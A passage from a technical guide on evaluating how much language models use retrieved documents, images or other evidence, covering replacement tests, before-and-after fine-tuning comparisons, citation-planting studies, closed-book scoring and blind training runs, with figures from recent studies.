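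A single figure for "reliance on context" therefore describes a model poorly. It also makes remedies hard to judge, because increasing reliance can help with some tasks and hurt others. For example, adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted the model's belief improved answers that had to come from the passage but worsened answers that had to come from memory.

In medicine, following the document can be dangerous. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions that medical experts had answered by reviewing clinical trials. Each asks whether, given these studies, an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure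 drug might become a trial of a bowling ball or mustard gas.

Nine models treated all of these replacements much like the real treatments. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often when the treatment was absurd. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the replacements raised the average rate of "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points in every model. With toxic substances, up to 80% of the written reasoning contained no sign that anything was wrong. In a case study of one model, its internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a medical treatment after about six mentions in the trial reports.

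This differs slightly from a replacement test because the question changes along with the evidence, while the correct answer stays the same. In the models' defence, the question asks what the studies found, and "higher" can accurately summarise a fraudulent trial. But a patient who asks about a treatment needs to know that the trial is nonsense, and the models rarely said so. Mo and colleagues don't propose a rule for when a model should stop following its evidence.

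Some developers train models to resist their documents. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a reinforcement-learning method called Knowledgeable-R1. For each question, the model writes some answers without the document and some with it. Training then makes the answers written without the document more or less likely when the document is present, depending on how they score against the answers written with it. It also reduces the penalty when an answer from memory scores worse, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory. Half the ConFiQA training documents are correct and half are wrong, and the reward depends on the true answer.

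Training with Knowledgeable-R1 had its intended effect. On one set of questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer closed-book, the model gave the right answer despite a wrong document 19.8% of the time before training, 46.5% after ordinary GRPO, and 79.6% after Knowledgeable-R1. After Knowledgeable-R1, the model still used documents. On questions it got wrong from memory, it was right 69.1% of the time when it had a correct document, close to the 72.2% for ordinary GRPO.

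A replacement test on familiar facts would show severe neglect in this model, and that would accurately describe its behaviour. Ignoring the altered documents is the right behaviour if they represent misinformation, but it will produce outdated answers if they represent updates. The training treats every disagreement with the benchmark's true answer as an error, so it does little to teach the model to distinguish a false document from a true update to a fact it learned earlier.

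### Deciding what counts as a pass

The developer has to settle the desired behaviour before running the test, preferably for each kind of evidence the model will receive. For example:

| Evidence input | What the edit changes | Behaviour the developer might want |
|---|---|---|
| The company's current price list | One price | Give the new price |
| A patient's test result | A value, within the possible range | Give the new value |
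| A drug leaflet | The dose, to a dangerous one | Warn the user and don't recommend the dose |
| A page from the open web | A well-known fact, to a false one | Keep the old answer, or give both and explain the conflict |

Xu and colleagues similarly warn against treating obedience to altered documents, which their own test measures, as a general standard of trustworthiness. For the price list, any reply with the old price is a failure. For the web page, the developer must decide whether a reply that gives both answers passes, and whether the old answer passes if the model never mentions that the page disagrees. If the model gives the old answer without comment, the user can't tell whether it weighed the page and rejected it or ignored it.

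The test prompt should include the same instructions as the deployed assistant. If the assistant is told to treat the price list as authoritative, a test without that instruction measures a preference that users will never encounter. The developer also has to choose how believable the edits should be and how many failures are acceptable before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is too easy to call Model B cautious when it keeps "Leeds" and Model A responsive when it switches to "Bristol".

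## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A developer can't tell from the fine-tuned checkpoint alone whether fine-tuning taught a model to ignore its evidence. A model that keeps answering "Leeds" when its document names Bristol may have done the same before fine-tuning. In tests on edited scientific papers by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B kept its old answer in 20.1% of eligible cases before further training and 35.8% after it, so the training accounts for only part of the final rate.

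### The difference in differences

The developer needs four scores: each of the two checkpoints with the original evidence and with the evidence removed or changed. If $S$ is a score such as accuracy or the log-probability of the correct answer, the difference in differences is

$$D = (S_{\text{tuned, with}} - S_{\text{tuned, without}}) - (S_{\text{start, with}} - S_{\text{start, without}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the evidence on the fine-tuned model, and the second is its effect on the starting model. A negative $D$ means the evidence makes less difference after fine-tuning. For the invented company model whose likelihood gain fell from 0.405 to 0.054 nats, $D$ is −0.351.

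The comparison works only if both checkpoints are tested with the same questions, prompts, evidence and decoding method. Always choosing the most probable token is the simplest method. The developer should also test several checkpoints from the middle of training, since reliance on evidence can rise and then fall.

Mahadi and colleagues applied this design to their questions on Bangladeshi law. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points when they supplied the deciding section of law and by 13.3 points when they supplied no law, so better reading of the law appears to explain little of the gain. The difference, $D$, is 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −7.6 to 9.8. Across their six models, $D$ ranged from −1.8 to 5.1, and every interval included zero. With 150 questions the intervals were wide,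 so fine-tuning could have changed the benefit of the law by several points without the study detecting it.

$D$ can also be positive when fine-tuning makes a model less accurate. The largest value, 5.1, came from Gemma-4-E2B, whose accuracy fell by 11.1 points without the law and by 6.0 points with it. The law made more difference after fine-tuning because the model had become worse at answering without it.

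The choice of evidence matters as much when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning as it does for a single checkpoint. When Mahadi and colleagues replaced the deciding section with another section of the same act, the measured benefit of the deciding section for Qwen3.5-0.8B was 8.0 points before fine-tuning and 14.0 after. This gives a $D$ of 6.0, for which they report no interval, compared with 1.1 when they removed all the law. On English bar-examination questions, $D$ for Qwen3.5-4B was −4.5 when a keyword search supplied the law and 0.8 when a search by meaning did.

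The design also works with a replacement test. Xu and colleagues compared accuracy on original papers with accuracy on edited ones, counting an answer as correct if it matched the paper the model was given. They mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a larger "teacher" model supplies target probabilities for each token. They also fine-tuned the same starting model on answers alone and, separately, on the teacher's written reasoning when it led to a correct answer.

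| Training | Accuracy on original papers | Accuracy on edited papers | Change on edited papers minus change on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | −1.9 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | −4.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | −8.7 |

Methods that improved ordinary accuracy more also reduced accuracy on the edited papers more. The interval for on-policy distillation runs from −12.4 to −5.1, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The change on a second dataset was −4.7. A developer choosing between these methods by ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that made the model least responsive to edits.

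This is good evidence that training changed how the model responds to its documents, but it doesn't explain why. The model may have become worse at reading them, or it may read them as well as before but have acquired stronger beliefs that compete with them.

### Newly learned facts

Fine-tuning on a subject usually teaches the model facts about it, so the evidence adds less. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned models on cybersecurity material and tested them on multiple-choice questions with no context. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

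Suppose Qwen3-8B had answered every question correctly when given the evidence, both before and after fine-tuning. The evidence would have added 46.2 points to its accuracy before and 3.2 points after. $D$ would be −43.0, even though the model could not have used the evidence any better at either checkpoint.

Trinh and colleagues studied context attribution, which scores each passage in the input for its contribution to the answer. Many of these methods delete passages and measure how far the answer's likelihood falls. In one of their examples, a passage from a software manual correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model can already produce the answer without the passage, deleting it barely changes the likelihood, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

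The researchers built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning material and three from held-out material. After fine-tuning, the scores from three methods based on likelihood fell, while those from a fourth method, which compares the model's internal states, changed only slightly. For all four methods, the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only loosely, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers used the scores to identify which passages the model had already learned, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

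Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure of the methods, because the passages still support the answers. For a developer looking for neglect, though, the scores correctly reflect that the answer depends less on the passage being there. They don't show that the passage is irrelevant or that the model has become a worse reader.

If the developer also measures closed-book accuracy on the same questions at both checkpoints, they can compute $D$ separately for facts that neither checkpoint knows and facts that only the fine-tuned one knows. If the effect of the evidence shrinks only for the newly learned facts, learning is the likely cause. Closed-book answers are noisy, so it is best to sort the questions using one set of wordings and compute $D$ with another. Otherwise some lucky guesses will count as knowledge and bias $D$ in a predictable direction.

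Questions about invented facts provide a further check, because fine-tuning can't have taught the model the answers. If the model answers these from documents as well as before, stronger memory is a more likely cause of ignored evidence than worse reading. Results from Xu and colleagues partly support the memory explanation. On-policy distillation raised the share of old answers by about 5 percentage points where the starting model had the weakest closed-book preference for them, and by about 20 where it had the strongest. But this preference is the starting model's, so the pattern doesn't show whether training strengthened the memory or made the model rely on it more.

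Closed-book accuracy can fall as well as rise. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained some models with relevant documents and others with irrelevant ones. The models trained with relevant documents were less accurate when tested without documents, and conflicting documents misled them more. Newly learned facts can't explain why they were misled more, but weaker knowledge might be part of the reason.

Fine-tuning may make it easier for a model to recall what it learned in pretraining, so checking that the test facts are absent from the fine-tuning data is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to isolate this effect. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on rare facts they had got wrong, then tested them on other facts that were common in pretraining data but that they had also failed to recall. Any improvement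 on the second set can't come from seeing those facts during reinforcement learning. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a model to search the web when answering questions about images, and found that the trained model answered more questions correctly without searching.

### Sharper probabilities

Fine-tuning often makes a model more confident whether or not it becomes more accurate. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked six models through supervised fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics. The average log-probability of the models' answers tended to rise from epoch to epoch, even where the answers got worse. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In work by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, it turned hedged choices between a key and a hammer into firmer ones.

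Sharpening changes likelihood gains even when the model uses its evidence as before. Suppose a question has two possible answers and fine-tuning squares the odds of each, so that 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 but the model's preferred answer stays the same. The table shows how this changes the likelihood of the correct answer on two invented questions, one that the model could mostly answer from memory and one that it couldn't.

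| Question | Checkpoint | Probability with document | Probability without | Likelihood gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly known | Starting | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Partly known | Fine-tuned | 0.988 | 0.692 | 0.36 | 3.58 |
| Unknown | Starting | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Unknown | Fine-tuned | 0.941 | 0.059 | 2.77 | 5.55 |

The likelihood gain falls slightly on the first question and doubles on the second. The effect on the log-odds doubles on both. A developer could report that fine-tuning weakened or strengthened the use of evidence, depending on the question and the scale.

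The developer can correct for this by counting answers as well as measuring likelihoods. If each checkpoint always gives its most probable answer, sharpening its probabilities uniformly can't change how often a replacement test succeeds. The developer can also estimate the sharpening on separate questions and undo it, by dividing each checkpoint's scores by a constant (a "temperature") chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. This correction is only approximate, because the sharpening is not uniform. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that confidence also rose somewhat with an answer's similarity to the training data on some tasks. It also found that fine-tuning made confidence a worse guide to an answer's quality in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and a better guide in the other 104, so the developer has to measure the effect in each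 new checkpoint.

### Templates and answer formats

The same prompts may suit one checkpoint better than the other. For example, Mahadi and colleagues' models learned from fine-tuning to give their answers on a line with a fixed format. The untuned Qwen3.5-2B used that format in only 5.8% of its replies, so a scoring program that accepted only that format marked almost all of its answers wrong.

The second subtraction cancels this problem only if the penalty lowers the starting model's score by the same number of points with and without the evidence, which is unlikely. Suppose the starting model chooses the right answer 50% of the time with a document and 30% without it, but the scoring program can read only one reply in ten. The model scores 5% and 3%, so the document appears to add 2 points. If fine-tuning teaches only the format, the scores become 50% and 30%, and the document appears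 to add 20 points. $D$ is then 18 points, although the model's use of the document hasn't changed.

For multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities of the option letters avoids the problem. For other kinds of question, the developer should report the share of replies that were readable in each of the four conditions. If that share differs much between conditions, accuracy alone is not a reliable basis for $D$.

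Chat templates, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, also complicate the comparison when the starting model has never been tuned for conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning increased the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points, and that adding the chat template increased it by another 2.7. Comparing a base model without the template to a tuned model with it would mix the two effects. Running each checkpoint with and without the template separates them.

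### Refusals that change which questions count

If a developer scores a model only on the questions it answers, a change in its willingness to answer also changes which questions are scored. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared models tuned to abstain with their starting models on the same 1,000 questions. One 3-billion-parameter model, trained with Trust-Align, declined 395 questions that were answerable from the supplied documents or the model's own knowledge. Its starting model had answered 43.2% of these correctly. Those questions would count towards the starting model's score but not the tuned model's.

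*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 model after each stage of its post-training and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards made the model worse at recognizing when to abstain.

The developer should keep every question in the comparison and record each reply as right, wrong, a refusal or unreadable, for both checkpoints and both versions of the evidence. The developer can also run a second analysis on only the questions that both checkpoints answered with both versions. This compares the same questions throughout, but those questions may be unusually easy, so the second analysis can't replace the full count.

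Xu and colleagues point out that their figures for old answers have the same problem. The figures cover only questions that each model answered correctly from the original paper, and that set of questions changes with training. Multiplying each figure by the model's accuracy on the originals converts it to a share of all questions. Before on-policy distillation, the model was right on the original and kept that answer after the edit on about 10% of all questions (0.490 × 0.201), compared with about 19% afterwards (0.524 × 0.358). The changing set of questions therefore does not fully explain the increase.

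### Citations attached after the answer

Researchers have used the same before-and-after design to test whether training affects citations. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. A model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany could unfaithfully cite a document about the city's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

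They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took short phrases, usually two to four words, from the model's cited statements, added them to other documents, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document for the added phrase 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

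Wallat and colleagues infer that the model often picks its citations by matching words. The experiment has no control with unedited documents, so it can't show how many of these citations the added words caused. The model is likely to keep citing a document it already cites, whatever words are added. They also tested only one model, so the results can't show whether training caused the word matching.

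### One starting model and three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added both the control and the comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from that model by reinforcement learning. The rewards for all three depend on correct final answers, and R-Search also gets some reward for steps in its search. None of the rewards checks citations.

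Each model answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three use Wikipedia passages (Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID) and one uses text from the web (RAGTruth). For each question, every model received the same five passages and could not run its own searches. Every model also received the same instruction to end each sentence with exactly one citation, or to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

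The researchers then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a cited sentence and added them to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence. In one case, the starting model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and had cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

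For each sentence, they took the rate at which the model cited the passage with the planted words and subtracted the rate without them (the control rate). In the main test, the control rate is zero almost by definition, because removing the words restores the original input. A model that always picks its most probable token then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the starting model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. After planting, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, so this rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words, they found that planting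 caused 10.6% to 19.7% of these sentences to cite the wrong passage.

In the main test, the models followed the planted words at these rates, with each agent's difference from the starting model in brackets:

| Dataset | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% (−1.2) | 14.1% (+0.1) | 14.7% (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% (+4.3) | 7.5% (−1.6) | 12.2% (+3.1) |
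| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% (−0.9) | 13.6% (−1.2) | 18.6% (+3.8) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% (+1.3) | 3.6% (+0.8) | 5.9% (+3.0) |

The starting model already tended to ignore its evidence, so testing Search-R1 alone would have shown a 12.8% rate on Natural Questions but not what effect training had.

To judge which differences could be due to chance, Khan and Bhuyan resampled whole questions 2,000 times and recomputed the result each time. Resampling individual sentences would have made the results look more precise than they were, because as many as seven sentences can come from the same answer. They estimate that if training had changed the rate by about 7 points, a study of this design would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

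Take Search-R1 on QAMPARI. It followed the planted words in 38 of 283 sentences, or 13.4%, and the starting model did so in 29 of 319, or 9.1%. Both control rates are zero, so the difference in differences is

$$(13.4 - 0) - (9.1 - 0) = 4.3 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 9.7, so the data are compatible with no change and also with the rate roughly doubling. Given the interval's width, a study of this size would detect a true shift of 4.3 points less than half the time. The result in this cell therefore doesn't establish whether training harmed the citations or left them unchanged.

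The questions in this cell also differ between the two models. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the starting model. After Khan and Bhuyan discarded replies in the wrong format, 186 questions remained for Search-R1 and 241 for the starting model. If Search-R1 declined the questions where citing is hardest, its rate is too low. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered would help.

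These refusals may not generalize to other fine-tuned models. EchoSpec found that Search-R1 training made a model much less likely to abstain when its evidence was missing, but the trained agent here abstained more than its starting model. Khan and Bhuyan suggest that an agent trained to search again may decline to answer when it can't search.

R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth (interval 1.2 to 4.8) was the only one of the twelve differences that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. RAGTruth yields many more sentences than the other datasets, so it can reveal smaller shifts. R-Search's rate was higher than the starting model's on all four datasets, but the RAGTruth increase was no longer significant when the researchers planted words in unrelated passages or counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The evidence that training made R-Search's citations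 slightly worse is therefore suggestive at best.

The study found no clear change for Search-R1 and ReSearch, though it would probably have found a large one. R-Search's increase can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the agents also differ from their starting model in having been fine-tuned at all and in having trained on search data. A model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning would help separate these effects.

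### Why citations don't settle whether answers use the evidence

Khan and Bhuyan's test leaves the supporting passage in place and measures only where the citation goes. A model could read Ledger's name in the article, answer from it, and then choose a citation by matching words. Planting would move the citation even though the answer depended on the evidence. Another model could answer from memory, cite the article about Ledger every time, and pass the test while neglecting its evidence.

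Training could therefore make answers more or less dependent on the passages without changing the citation results. A moved citation is also ambiguous. Once the researchers have added the words, the passage contains part of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and have not checked by hand how often it occurs.

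Using fixed passages also limits the result. It makes the comparison fair, because every model sees the same evidence, but it leaves out the searching that the agents learned to do. An agent might treat a passage differently when it has searched for that passage itself, and this comparison would miss any change that training made to that behaviour.

To find out whether training changed how much the answers depend on the evidence, a developer could keep the same four models and questions but edit the supporting passages. For example, the developer could replace Heath Ledger with another actor wherever the passages identify who played the Joker, then check which models change their answer. Subtracting the starting model's rate of switching from each agent's would measure how much more or less the answers follow the evidence after training.

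## Checking whether training could be passed without the evidence

Comparing a model with its starting version shows what fine-tuning changed, but not whether the model had to read the evidence to do well in training. To find out, a developer can count how many training examples the starting model answers correctly closed-book, and can repeat the training with the evidence removed. Counting takes much less compute than retraining, so it comes first.

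### Scoring training examples closed-book

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the starting model each training question without its evidence and computes the log-probability of the target answer. This value differs widely between two of the invented examples used earlier. In the company example, the starting model gave the target answer a probability of 0.60 without the document. The loss (the negative log-probability) was 0.51 nats, so the document could reduce it by at most that much. In the clinic example, "Leicester" had a probability of about 0.01 without the document, a loss of 4.66 nats, and the document removed almost all of it. Training on the clinic example therefore rewards reading the document far more than training on the company example does.

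In a long target, the developer should again score only the words that the evidence determines. Goyal and colleagues used a closed-book score of this kind, averaged over tokens, to filter out 25% of examples. Repeating the scoring on a later checkpoint is worthwhile because evidence can become redundant during training.

In reinforcement learning there may be no target text to score. The developer can instead sample several closed-book answers to each question and count how many earn the reward. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, did this with questions about images. They sampled 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without it, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images. For question $i$, the benefit of the image is

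$$\Delta q_i = b_i - q_{\text{blind},i}$$

where $b_i$ is the share of correct answers with the image and $q_{\text{blind},i}$ is the share without it. On questions that the researchers had designed to require the image, the model got 133 of 46,080 blind answers right, or 0.3%. The image raised the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points on these questions, and by 13 points on ordinary questions from ViRL39K, a public training set.

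The blind success rate indicates how often training could reward an answer that didn't use the evidence. With GRPO, correctness affects the weights only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. For a group of $G$ answers that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model succeeds 50% of the time without the image, 94% of groups of five attempts will contain both successes and failures. At a 0.3% success rate, at most 1.5% of groups will, so a model without the image would have almost nothing to learn from.

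Sixteen blind attempts per question are enough to estimate the success rate across a dataset, but not for a single question. A question with no successes in 16 blind attempts could still have a true blind success rate of up to about 17%. The success rate with the evidence matters too, because the model learns little about reading the evidence from a question it always gets wrong.

Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. If $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without the image is

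$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Ye and colleagues applied this to a 3B (3-billion-parameter) model on two image benchmarks. The model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without on BLINK, and 46.5% with images and 39.4% without on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Without images, it keeps about 85% of its raw accuracy on both benchmarks. Guessing alone would score 37.7% on BLINK and 26.0% on MathVerse. After correcting for guessing, the model keeps 27% of its accuracy on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

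The results also depend on the model. On the same ViRL39K questions with free-form answers, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy without the images and InternVL3-9B kept 49%. So a developer can't rely on an audit that used a different model.

### Scoring examples by attention

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* presents a way to score context dependency without removing any text. The researchers ran a small chat model over existing conversations. For each token of a response, they added up the attention the model gave to everything the user had written, using the attention head with the highest total in one middle layer. They then averaged these totals over the response.

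A response counted as context-dependent if its score was above 0.6. By this standard, 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended on context. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. At 0.5 the WizardLM figure is 34%, and at 0.8 it is 6%, which is lower than UltraChat's 11% at the same cutoff.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, adding a special marker to the high-scoring instructions, and included the marker in every test question. Accuracy on SQuAD was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases. One Llama 2 model's score for finding a sentence hidden in a long text also rose from 34% to 70%, although its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

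The score picks out useful examples, but it is weak evidence that an example requires its document. The user's text includes the question, so a response could score highly because the model attended only to the question. A model can also attend to a passage and still give the answer it would have given without it. The researchers treat attention as a proxy. When they artificially raised attention to the user's text in two Llama 2 models, the models got slightly better at finding a hidden sentence and slightly worse at a reading test that involves arithmetic. Closed-book scoring measures more directly whether an example requires its document.

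### What a model could learn from the rest of the dataset

Closed-book scores from the starting model can miss patterns that a model would pick up during training. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEEPHYS PRO* that a single physics question may be unsolvable without its diagram, while thousands of such questions share answer ranges, formula templates and habits of wording that a model can exploit. Measuring how much these patterns help requires training a model without the evidence.

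Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and labels, and another on the labels with an empty input. An example's pointwise V-information (PVI) is the log-probability of its correct label under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. V stands for a family of models, such as all those one could get by fine-tuning BERT, an early Google language model. The average PVI over a dataset is its V-information, the information about the labels that models in this family can use. Encrypting the inputs would leave the information in them intact, but BERT could no longer use it.

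To measure the value of a document rather than the whole input, the developer keeps the question in both training runs and removes only the document:

$$\text{PVI}(e \to a \mid q) = \log_2 p_{\text{with}}(a \mid q, e) - \log_2 p_{\text{blind}}(a \mid q)$$

This looks like the likelihood gain, measured in bits instead of nats, but the two probabilities come from separately trained models, so the blind model could learn the answer format and any patterns that make the document unnecessary.

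Each example in SNLI, a Stanford dataset, has a premise, which serves as the evidence, and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BERT got an average of about 1.19 bits of usable information about the label from the full input and 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone, so nearly half of that information was available without the premise. An audit of BERT before fine-tuning could not have found this, because the model had not yet learned what the labels mean.

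A low PVI can mean that the blind model already predicts the answer well, that the model given the evidence cannot use it, or that the example is mislabelled. The developer should therefore look at the probability the blind model assigns to the answer, which is high only when the evidence is redundant.

Scores for individual examples can be noisy too. Scores from different kinds of model correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on a grammar dataset with less usable information. Scores should also come from examples that the models didn't train on. To score a whole training set, a developer can train on half of it, score the other half, and then swap.

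In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) extend the method to written answers by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, and define a set of pass-or-fail tests. Part of an input passes their necessity test if it adds more than 0.01 bits to what the rest of the input provides, and counts as redundant if it adds less. They used the tests to look for shortcuts. For example, when a model predicted which of two Reddit replies people preferred, the full text gave it 0.117 bits, and the difference in length alone gave it 0.066. They did not use the tests to study retrieved documents. If a developer applies the necessity test to documents, averaging can hide one decisive word, as in the Leicester example.

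Zhang and colleagues used a small model's scores to select training data for a 7B model. Removing the preference pairs with negative scores raised the 7B model's accuracy on one dataset from 60.4% to 64.6%, compared with 60.7% after removing the same number at random. A small model's scores may be less reliable for identifying redundant documents, since it has learned fewer facts and will need documents to answer questions that a larger model could answer without them.

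### Training a model blind

PVI already includes a simple case of blind training, since it uses a copy of the model that is both trained and tested without the evidence. A full blind-training experiment also tests the model with the evidence restored, to measure how much of the usual improvement a model can get from training that never included it.

1. Start a normal run and a blind run from the same checkpoint, with the same questions, reward, settings and number of steps. Remove or blank out the evidence in the blind run.
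2. Test the starting model and both trained models with the real evidence.
3. Test all three again without it.

If $S$ is a score measured with the evidence present, the share of the normal improvement that the blind run recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{blind}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Ye and colleagues ran this experiment on Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. During training, each question came with its real diagram, a caption, a plain gray image or no image. The starting model wrote the captions from the diagrams without seeing the questions. The researchers trained three models in each condition and tested them on 601 new questions, with these average gains in percentage points:

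| Training input | Gain with real test images | Share of the normal gain | Gain with gray test images | Gain with no test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 72% | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Gray image | 12.5 | 52% | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The starting model scored 17.5% with real images, 9.0% with gray ones and 6.8% with none. Training without visual information produced more than half of the normal improvement, but almost all of that improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the test images.

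The share was larger for the 7B model. Normal training raised its accuracy from 23.5% to 48.3%, and training with gray images raised it to 42.8%, achieving 78% of that gain. The 95% interval for this share is 64% to 92%, but it accounts only for the choice of test questions. Each condition had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the share would vary across runs.

### Needing evidence is different from learning to use it

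A model can improve at using a diagram's contents without getting better at reading the diagram. These results therefore need not conflict, even though the blind-trained models needed images they never saw in training.

Suppose a model reads a diagram correctly 50% of the time, and solves 40% of the problems whose diagrams it has read correctly. It can't solve any problem without the diagram, so its accuracy is 20% with diagrams and zero without. Blind training then improves its geometry, and it solves 70% of the problems whose diagrams it reads correctly. Its accuracy rises to 35% with diagrams and stays at zero without them. Removing the diagrams now lowers its accuracy by 35 points instead of 20, although the model still reads only 50% of them correctly.

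A removal test would correctly show that the trained model depends on its diagrams, but not that it learned this dependence, or anything else, from the diagrams in its training.

The difference in differences has the same weakness. In the Geometry3K results, switching the test images from gray to real made a difference of 1.9 points before normal training and 23.8 points after it, an increase of 21.9. The same calculation gives an increase of 11.1 points for the model trained on gray images, which can't have learned anything from the images it saw, so an increase alone doesn't show that a model learned from its training images. A developer who wants to credit the training evidence with an improvement needs the blind run as a comparison.

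A recovery share of 52% shows that a model could get about half of the improvement without images. It doesn't show that half of the normal model's improvement was unrelated to images, because two runs can reach similar scores by learning different things.

The blind runs also did not learn to answer geometry questions without diagrams, even though they gained much of the benefit of training. The model trained on gray images still got only about 10% of the test questions right when given a gray image.

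Better formatting explains at most part of the gain. On the 497 questions where the starting model already gave a readable answer, the blind runs still recovered 51% to 54% of the normal gain.

### Scores that rose while a visual skill declined

Ye and colleagues also used paired scoring, with images that differ in one fact, to test particular visual skills. In one test, an arrow marks a point on a plot and the model reads the point's value. In another, which they call grounding, the question names a point and the model must find it and read its coordinate.

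Geometry training improved the 3B model's reading of marked values by 14.3 points with real images and by 13.8 with gray ones. Its grounding hardly changed, rising by 1.8 points with real images, which the researchers consider equivalent to zero, and falling by 2.8 with gray ones. So most of its gain on these visual tests was in reading marked values, which it could learn almost as well without real images. The 7B model's grounding, by contrast, rose by 3.5 points with real images and by only 1.2 with gray ones.

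Longer training made grounding worse even with real images. In two runs of 400 steps, the 3B model's score on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to peaks near 49%, then slipped to 43.6% and 45.3%. Its grounding score started at 45.5%, rose slightly, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%. A developer looking only at Geometry3K would still have seen a large overall improvement.

These runs can't show what caused the loss, because they differed from the shorter runs in more than length. They also used unfiltered data, rewarded the answer format, and trained the image encoder. In the shorter runs, the three models trained on gray images each lost 45 to 51 grounding pairs that the starting model had solved. They mostly lost the same pairs and gave the same wrong answers, most often 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. Models trained on real images made many of the same errors, so the training images are unlikely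 to have caused them.

### Questions that a blind run cannot learn from

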